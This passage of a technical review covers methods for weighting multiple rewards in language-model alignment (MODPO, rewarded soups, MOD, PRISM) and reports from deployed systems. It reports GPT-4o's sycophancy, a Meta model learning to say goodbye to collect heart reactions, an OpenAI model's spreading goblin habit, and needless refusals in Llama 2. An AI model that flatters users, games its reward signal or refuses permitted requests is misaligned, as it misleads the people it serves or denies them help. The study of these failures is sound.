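Both baselines are reward-free, so these results don't show how an explicit reward model affects the weights. Zhou and colleagues came closer by comparing DPO loss weighting with MODPO, which applies the weights to rewards. They replaced the human labels on 10,000 BeaverTails examples with labels from two existing reward models. They then treated those models as the true goals, which let them measure exactly how well each trained policy did.

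MODPO produced better fronts than loss weighting, which drops the reward term, at both KL strengths that Zhou and colleagues tried. They suggest that learning from two noisy sets of preferences at once may hinder training. Another possible explanation is that loss weighting counts votes, whereas MODPO weights rewards. The fronts plot average true rewards, which a weighted sum of rewards is designed to maximise and a weighted sum of losses is not.

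Zhou and colleagues also tested MODPO with an explicit reward model, a layer that turns the language model's internal representation into a score, and with an implicit one, the log-ratio between a DPO-trained policy and the reference model. The resulting fronts were similar, and neither version was consistently better. This is the most direct evidence on whether explicit reward models are the problem, and it suggests they are not, at least for the quality of the front. The study did not test whether each weight led to the right point on the front.

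The MODPO loss contains preference weights, and the published code takes them as an argument, but Chen and colleagues' table of methods marks MODPO as not accepting weights from the user. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that MODPO needs a new language model for each set of weights. RACO does too, so the table makes the difference between the two methods look larger than it is.

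Liu and colleagues compared AMoPO with MODPO, using an explicit reward model for MODPO. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMoPO won 63.9% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against a fixed GPT-4 baseline, and MODPO won 55.7%. But SimPO, which trains on a single goal, scored 58.6%, so much of the gap between AMoPO and MODPO may come from factors other than weights. Liu and colleagues ran MODPO only with equal weights, and AlpacaEval 2 measures only overall quality.

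Gupta and colleagues combine the two approaches in MO-ODPO. The method samples two answers from the current policy, scores them with explicit reward models and adds the weighted scores. The answer with the higher sum becomes the winner of an ordinary DPO pair. In the example with leads of +4 and −1, the first answer always wins because its weighted sum is higher. The weights set how much of one reward offsets another when the winner is chosen, but the loss ignores how far ahead the winner is. Gupta and colleagues scale every reward to roughly 0 to 1 beforehand, which gives the weights a common unit.

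They trained one PaLM 2 model with the weights in its prompt and tested it at eleven weight settings on two tasks, one trading helpfulness against harmlessness and the other summary quality against factual consistency. In both tasks, the outcomes were spread evenly along the Pareto front. A baseline with the same kind of reward models and the same prompt format was trained with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of their scores, and its behaviour responded less to the weights. Since both methods used explicit reward models, the difference must have come from how they used the scores in training.

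## Comparisons of methods that combine policies instead of rewards

Most of the methods described so far apply the weights during training. A developer can instead train one policy per goal and apply the weights afterwards. For the summariser, the developer would train one policy to write good summaries and another to write short ones, then blend them with weights of 80 to 20. Two training runs are then enough for any weighting, and the developer doesn't have to add a quality score to a conciseness score. Whether this preserves the user's weights depends on how the developer blends the policies and how far training has moved each one from the starting model.

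### Averaging parameters

An early version of the idea blends the networks themselves. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ sum to one. One experiment used two copies of LLaMA-7B, one trained on a reward model for the completeness of summaries and the other on a reward model for factuality. The front from averaging their parameters was compared with the front from retraining on weighted sums of the two rewards. Each front was scored by the area between it and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging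 therefore needed only two training runs to come close to a front that normally takes many.

Rame and colleagues prove that if the averaged policies cover the whole Pareto front, then for any weights a user sets, some set of averaging coefficients is optimal. Those coefficients may differ from the user's weights, so a good front doesn't show that the weights are the right coefficients. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the weights as coefficients anyway or trying several sets of coefficients on validation examples and keeping the set that maximises the user's reward. The second option needs a formula for the user's reward, so it again depends on the weighted sum of rewards and their units.

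Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the best policy for a weighted reward need not be any average of the networks trained on the separate rewards. They also point out that two networks can behave identically and still average badly. Reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves its output unchanged, because the layer multiplies the matrices together, but averaging the original and reversed layers equally sets both matrices to zero. Copies fine-tuned from a common start are unlikely to differ this drastically, but their average still depends on how far training moved each copy's parameters. If $\theta_0$ is the common start, $\theta_i$ the parameters of copy $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its weight, the average equals $\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$, so a copy that moved twice as far shifts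 the average twice as much for the same weight.

A later method, *Bone Soups* (2025), produced better trade-offs between faithfulness and general preference in Reddit summaries than rewarded soups did. However, it mixes rewards again, because it trains its networks on combinations of rewards before merging the networks.

### Multiplying probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the policies' output probabilities and leave the parameters alone. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), multiplies the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, as Xiong and Singh's method does with DPO policies. The formula for the best policy explains why this works. If each policy is optimal for its own reward, and all of them share a reference model and a KL strength, then

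$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\sum_i w_i}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_w/\beta}$$

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards, so the developer gets that policy without training on the sum.

In the earlier example, the long summary scores 1.0 higher than the shorter one on quality and 2.5 lower on conciseness. At $\beta = 1$, the quality policy multiplies the odds in favour of the long summary by 2.72, and the conciseness policy multiplies them by 0.082. Raising these factors to the powers 0.8 and 0.2 and multiplying the results gives 1.35, as before.

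*MPO* proves the same identity for normalised rewards. The normalisation subtracts a number that depends only on the prompt, the reward and $\beta$. This removes the offset between two reward models, which would have cancelled anyway, but does not change the gaps between scores, so a conciseness model whose scores are stretched by a factor of 4 remains stretched by that factor.

### Unequal KL strengths change the weights

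The identity needs one KL strength for all the policies. If policy $i$ trained with its own strength $\beta_i$, on a reward model that stretches the intended scores by $a_i$, the product becomes

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i a_i r_i/\beta_i}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i a_i/\beta_i}{\sum_j w_j a_j/\beta_j}$$

The effective weights now depend on the KL strengths as well as the reward scales. With correctly scaled rewards, KL strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 turn equal weights of 0.5 into effective weights of 5 and 2.5, a split of 67% to 33%. The table gives other cases for the summariser.

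| KL strength, quality | KL strength, conciseness | 50:50 acts as | 80:20 acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50:50 | 80:20 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 67:33 | 89:11 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 33:67 | 67:33 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 80:20 | 94:6 |

The scale of a reward therefore still affects the combined result, through the training of each policy. If both policies use the same KL strength, the conciseness model, whose rewards are stretched by a factor of four, still turns weights of 80 to 20 into 50 to 50. Training the conciseness policy with four times the KL strength would cancel the error exactly, but the developer would have to know the factor.

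Training the separate policies with DPO doesn't avoid this problem, because the scale still depends on how often labellers agree. Under the length rule, the effective weight depends on how long the conciseness policy is trained.

A developer who knows the KL strengths can easily correct the weights. For policies trained at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, powers of one third and two thirds respectively restore equal weights, and the product behaves like a policy trained at a strength of 0.15. But the configured strength describes a policy accurately only once training has reached the optimum. If two policies are trained with the same $\beta$, and the quality policy has moved only halfway to its optimum in log-probabilities while the conciseness policy has reached its own, equal weights act like 33 for quality and 67 for conciseness. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that the effective KL strength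 of their single model, which receives the weights in its prompt, can differ from that of separately trained policies with the same setting, because the behaviour it shares across all weightings is shaped by each goal only at that goal's average weight.

Shi and colleagues show that imperfect policies cause a loss of at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any answer's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the policies are from the reference model. Errors in log-probability add up over the words of an answer, so the bound is weak for long answers.

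### Whole answers and single tokens

The product formula applies to complete answers. Sampling from it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so decoders instead multiply the policies' probabilities for the next token, rescale them to sum to one, and repeat. The two procedures give different results even when every policy is perfect.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives a small example with equal weights. Two policies write two-token answers, and both choose A first with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. After A, both policies find the two possible endings equally likely. After B, one policy gives the first ending a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. When the policies are combined over whole answers, this disagreement multiplies the weight of answers starting with B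 by 0.6, so A and B each get half the probability. A token-by-token decoder still picks B first 5/8 of the time because it doesn't account for the later disagreement.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same problem in real text. They combined GPT-2's probabilities for continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who were both. Multiplying the probabilities of whole strings gave results that correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities when the prompt asked for a physicist and author, but multiplying token by token gave a correlation of only 0.090. The token-by-token method gave too much probability to phrases like "a great guy", whose opening word suits both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan".

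Kurennoy and colleagues also measured how a correction changes the trade-off. Their corrected decoder generates several complete answers token by token, records how much the policies disagree along each one, and uses those records to accept or reject answers. At the same weights, with 17 candidates per prompt, the correction lowered helpfulness by 0.077 to 0.114 points and raised harmlessness by 0.042 to 0.090, as scored by two reward models. The uncorrected decoder had thus leaned slightly towards helpfulness. In a mathematics task that traded accuracy against brevity, the correction raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens.

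These shifts are small and come from decoding, whatever the source of the rewards. On the helpfulness task, the correction also lowered the weighted sum of the two scores at two of the three weightings. This is consistent with the theory, since the product maximises the weighted sum minus the KL penalty. In the mathematics test, using three candidates per prompt raised response time by 16% to 20%, and the number of generated tokens grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length for a family of answers built by repeating the two-token example.

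A developer can avoid running several policies at once by training a single model to imitate their blend. The product of the policies is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to them, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using such a sum to merge more than ten specialists into one model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one specialist, but the weights on the specialists are fixed after training. If this training treats the sampled text as given and matches one token at a time, it aims at the token-by-token product, so the same gap returns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an agentic expert and an alignment expert, with the type of task determining which expert the merged model learns from. This method assigns whole tasks to experts, so a user cannot set the trade-off between goals within an answer.

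### Experiments with MOD and MPO

Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately for summary quality and faithfulness, then combined the policies at eleven weightings using multi-objective decoding (MOD). MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters, and than retraining on the weighted sum of rewards. On an assistant task with three equally weighted goals, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD did worse than retraining when trading harmlessness against humour. Most of these results are Pareto fronts, so they don't show whether each weighting produced the intended trade-off.

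Another experiment shows that weights can be a poor guide to a mixture's performance when the policies have no common origin. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality. With a third of the weight on each, the mixture scored 22.0% on a coding test, lower than any of the three models alone. With 75% on the coding model, it scored 45.1%, above that model's own 41.7%. The models shared neither a reference model nor a KL strength, so the derivation cannot be used to predict either score.

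In most of the experiments in *MPO*, an algorithm chooses the weights that give the best result on the mixture's worst goal, instead of using weights set by a user. With Qwen2.5-7B and a KL strength of 0.5, the mixture beat the reference model in at least 53.1% of comparisons on each of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, compared with at least 50.0% for equal-weight rewarded soups. At a KL strength of 0.1, the algorithm gave the humour policy almost no weight because the harmlessness policy already had a high humour reward. A user would therefore be wrong to read the low weight as indifference to humour.

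### PRISM: one policy per reward and one for failures

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue for applying preference weights to policies instead of rewards. They argue that reward weights are "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs" because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration. They add that goals merged into one training signal compete within each update, so the policy ends up weaker on all of them.

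Their method, PRISM, released in July 2026, trains a positive policy for each reward and a shared negative policy that learns to produce answers failing on any goal. At each token, it adds the policies' logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Adding weighted logits is the same as multiplying the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The $\alpha_k$ are the user's weights, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the mixture downweights the negative policy's answers. All the policies share one network, and each has its own short learned prefix that makes the network produce that policy's outputs.

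Differences in reward scale do distort the user's weights, but combining policies instead of rewards doesn't by itself fix this. The derivation uses raw rewards and the same KL strength for every policy, so a reward with a larger scale would move its policy further. In practice, Liang and colleagues train each positive policy on advantages normalised within the group, which removes the differences in scale, as it does in GDPO. Even then, an easy goal such as correct formatting may move its policy further in training than a hard one.

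PRISM also separates the goals less completely than its derivation does. The combined policy generates the training answers and becomes the new reference model at each round, so the weights used during training shape every policy. The positive policies also all update the shared network. The negative policy penalises failure on any goal, even one the user weighted lightly, though a small $\gamma$ limits this effect.

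### Large gains in format, smaller ones in accuracy

Liang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. They tested the models on ScienceQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The overall score is the average of three rates: correct format, correct answer, and both together. The table compares PRISM with GRPO on summed rewards and with GDPO. It also shows accuracy alone, averaged over the two tests.

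| Model | Overall: GRPO | GDPO | PRISM | Accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 58.0 |

PRISM's 17.8-point gain on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B comes mostly from format. On GPQA, PRISM produced the right format 81.3% of the time, compared with 26.3% for GDPO, while accuracy differed less, at 33.0% for PRISM and 28.4% for GDPO. On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM beats the best baseline, the plain sum of rewards, by only 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report an overall score of 71.3, but this uses a GPQA average of 58.5 that doesn't match its three components. Those components average 47.6, which lowers the overall score to the 65.9 in the table and the gain from 8.0 points to 2.6.

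With learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM scored higher than the baselines on both goals in all three test sets. On one of them, it scored 3.17 and 3.65, against 3.03 and 3.49 for summed rewards. Like RACO's gains on both goals, these results are evidence of better optimisation but don't test the weights. In a tool-calling task, replacing the separate positive policies with a single shared one lowered format compliance by 1.2 percentage points and strict accuracy by 1.8, so separating them helped only modestly there.

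### Control at run time, and its cost

Liang and colleagues tested run-time control on tool calling with rewards for correctness, format and longer reasoning. They tried three settings, each with a weight of 0.55 on one goal, 0.25 on each of the other two, and $\gamma$ at 0.05. Each measure was highest when its goal had the largest weight, with 31.5% accuracy, 98.1% correct format and an average reasoning length of 108. When a user asked to buy two cinema tickets, the model called the purchasing tool in the setting that favored correctness and a tool that looks up showtimes in the other two.

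This test goes beyond overall performance by showing that the weights change behaviour in the right direction, but it doesn't measure how closely behaviour follows them. If the weights had no effect and the three measures were independent, all three would still peak at the matching setting about once in 27 tries. More importantly, a model with an effective weight of 0.9 where the user had set 0.55 could pass just as easily. No run compares the mixture with a policy trained on the same weighted rewards.

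This control requires extra computation for every answer. With $N$ rewards, PRISM runs $N+1$ policies at each token, so the arithmetic and the memory for the text being processed both grow in proportion to $N+1$. Running the policies as one batch avoids most of the delay. On eight H800 chips, an answer took 2.01 seconds with a single policy and 2.12 seconds with three rewards. MOD has to keep several models or sets of adapters in memory, whereas rewarded soups produce one network that needs no extra computation or memory to run.

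## What developers have reported from deployed systems

Users of commercial assistants usually can't set reward weights. Developers choose the weights and tend to keep them private, so the public evidence from released models consists of a few technical reports and OpenAI's explanations of two unwanted behaviors its models learned.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective.

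OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding a reward can reduce the influence of an existing one whose weight hasn't changed. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and a developer adds an uncorrelated reward with a weight of 0.3. If the new reward also has a standard deviation of 1, the primary reward's correlation with the total falls only to 0.96. If the new reward's standard deviation is 3, the correlation falls to 0.74. Rescaling a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down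 ratings would fix this problem, but the reward could still increase sycophancy because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline tests before launch found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That user trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same thing as the reward OpenAI had just added. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

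OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no weights or reward scales, and no results from the same update trained without the thumbs reward. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the cause may have been a combination of them. The incident is good evidence that changing the mix of rewards can cause problems in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but we can't determine from it how much of the sycophancy came from the weights.

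### A similar reward with published weights

Meta ran a more informative experiment on its own assistant, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on Love. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Live users sent each version at least a million prompts.

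| Weight on Love | Share of total weight | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in Love reactions, so behaviour followed the weight closely on this measure. The gains are imprecise because users give Love reactions to only about one message in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval is 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger one. The helpfulness figures need more caution because, if they are percentages of a Bradley–Terry score, their size depends on where that score's zero is set. Even so, the larger weight clearly reduced helpfulness more.

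The model with the largest Love weight had also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one exchange, the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The weight worked as intended here, but the reward model rewarded behavior that Meta didn't want.

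Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of combining the two linearly. Their weights also differ from those the summariser's user sets. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than two scores for the same answer.

The experiment by Han and colleagues makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because a reward based on user reactions changed a model's tone when everything else stayed fixed. But they did not measure sycophancy, and their reward used heart reactions rather than the thumbs-up in OpenAI's explanation.

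### A reward that spread beyond its prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a single reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other users.

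OpenAI compared answers that used words for creatures, such as "goblin", with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI suggests that some of these answers then entered the training data for later models and reinforced the habit.

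The Nerdy reward effectively had a weight of zero on ordinary prompts, yet it still changed the answers to them. Rescaling or normalising the rewards would not prevent this, because the same network answers both kinds of prompt. The evidence of cause is stronger here than for sycophancy, because OpenAI inspected the reward and tracked the habit through training. But OpenAI did not report a training run that removed only this reward, and its remedy also filtered the training data.

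### Llama 2 chose one score per answer

Some developers avoid weights altogether. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), partly because the two goals might confuse a single reward model. In the final stage of training, each answer received only one of the two scores:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

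where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1.

Suppose one answer scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, while another scores 0.70 and 0.95. With weights of 80% for helpfulness and 20% for safety, the sums are 0.77 and 0.75, so the unsafe answer ranks higher. Under Meta's rule, the answers score 0.05 and 0.70 on an ordinary prompt. A higher helpfulness score can't make up for a safety score below the threshold. In a weighted sum it can, unless the developer limits the scores and chooses the weights to prevent it.

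The guarantee has gaps, however. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 still outranks a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10. The rule also works only when the safety model recognises unsafe answers. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers it flagged at this threshold were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. On an ordinary prompt, the missed answers would have kept their full helpfulness score. A fixed threshold also requires a score to mean the same thing on every prompt, which pairwise training doesn't ensure because of the offsets.

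Meta's threshold doesn't allow a gradual trade-off between safety and helpfulness, so a user who wanted slightly more caution would have no weight to adjust. On ordinary prompts, safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 count the same. On risky prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a bare refusal can score as well as a careful answer that offers safe help.

After choosing either the safety or the helpfulness score, Meta converted it to log-odds, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation to stabilise training and balance the reward against the KL penalty. These steps keep the answers in the same order, but they don't put the two reward models on a common scale because they come after the choice of score. If safety scores vary more than helpfulness scores, prompts tagged as risky can still have more influence on training.

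Meta did not compare the rule with a weighted sum, but it varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Needless refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they were only about 0.05% of answers on the ordinary helpfulness test. They were much more frequent on 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

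### GPT-5 multiplies the scores

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the choice between two scores with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both from 0 to 1, and use the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0 and earns no reward. An answer can also earn a higher helpfulness score by explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative, so a bare refusal no longer scores as well as useful, safe help.

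Multiplying the scores solves part of the scale problem. If every helpfulness score were four times as large, every reward would be too, and the answers would stay in the same order. But adding a constant to every helpfulness score could change the order, so the method needs scores with a meaningful zero.

Multiplying the scores still implies a trade-off, even without explicit weights. Doubling helpfulness makes up for halving safety, so an answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ gets a higher reward than a completely safe answer with $h = 0.5$. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the reward enforces a strict limit only for violations with $s = 0$.

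OpenAI tested the approach by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier o3 model by similar margins, but those two models differ in many other ways. Neither comparison included a model trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, and the new training also changed the example answers that the model learned from, so the results can't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards.

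An earlier OpenAI method added scores together but did not ask anyone to choose the weights. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with a helpfulness reward model and added scores for features such as an apology or judgemental language. They specified which kinds of answer should rank above others, then fitted the weights so that the better answer's total would be at least 1 point higher. If the helpfulness model scores an unsafe answer 2 points above a safe one, the safety features have to favour the safe answer by 3 points. If the helpfulness scores are multiplied by four, the safety features have to favour it by 9 points, and refitting the weights makes that adjustment.

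In human evaluations of the experimental models, this method avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. Training on human safety labels avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases and needless refusals in 84.7%. Under this method, the developer controls the order of answers, and the weights are meaningful only with the reward model they were fitted to.

### Published weights with different meanings

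A few developers publish their reward values. The French company Mistral describes the rewards for its mathematics and coding model in *Magistral* (2025). An answer gets 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct solution. It gets 0.1 more for using the same language throughout and loses up to 0.1 for excessive length. An answer in the wrong format gets 0 and is not graded further.

Mistral subtracts the average reward within each group of answers, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch. If the answers in a group differ only in language, their advantages are a ninth as large as in a group from the same batch whose answers differ only in correctness and split in the same proportions. Standard GRPO would give both groups advantages of the same size. Automatic checks award the points for language and correctness, so the units are also fixed, and the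 published point values are close to the actual exchange rates. Mistral reports that the language reward was enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing, while the model maintained its reasoning performance.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) combines rewards with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to train a model that judges the safety of AI agents. Following *GDPO*, it normalises each reward separately before applying the weights, so each weight describes that reward's share of influence on the update. Comparing a weight of 0.3 here with a reward of 0.1 in *Magistral* would therefore be misleading, because they are different kinds of quantity.

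DeepSeek added its rewards together without publishing any reward weights. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each answer to a general query receives either a helpfulness or a safety score, plus rewards for format and for the share of words in the right language. The language reward runs from 0 to 1, but the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, and its score has no natural range. Readers therefore can't work out how much helpfulness the model would give up for consistent language. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because it made the answers easier to read.

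DeepSeek also used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit their errors. A developer can thus reduce a reward's effect without changing its weight, and readers could not detect this from a list of weights alone.

### Accuracy, likes and clicks at JD.com

The Chinese online retailer JD.com faced a conflict between accuracy and user reactions on its product pages. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find and explain technical terms in product descriptions. Shoppers could click on a term and like or dislike the explanation. Separate rewards covered completeness, accuracy, coverage, user interest and the discovery of new terms. Mao and colleagues argue that adding such rewards together can let one dominate.

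Their method, MMPO, first corrects the feedback for how often shoppers saw each product. It then tries to separate the goals' gradients, giving priority to basic quality. It builds a set of perpendicular directions $U$ from the gradients and rewrites the weighted gradient $g_{\text{sum}}$ in terms of them:

$$c = U^\top g_{\text{sum}}, \qquad g_{\text{update}} = Uc$$

As written, this step changes nothing, because the weighted gradient already lies in the span of these directions and $Uc$ therefore equals $g_{\text{sum}}$. MMPO changes the update only when it then limits each component of $c$ to a range taken from gradients for prompts that stress completeness, accuracy and coverage. This protects those three goals by overriding the weights when an update goes outside the range.

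The results fit this reading. Adding the separation step to GRPO raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% and slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the limits instead raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy from 62.5% to 72.8%. The size of the overall gain is uncertain because GRPO's completeness was 59.6% in this smaller test but around 84% in the main comparison, while MMPO's was about 93% and 94%, respectively.

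JD.com tested the system with shoppers for two weeks, using 10% of traffic to compare an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MMPO against DeepSeek-V3. Sales through the feature rose by 5.1% and orders by 3.1%. The two systems used different underlying models, and JD.com compared MMPO with GRPO and GDPO only offline. The published trial results leave out accuracy, likes and dislikes, so they don't show whether the deployed model struck the balance that JD.com wanted.
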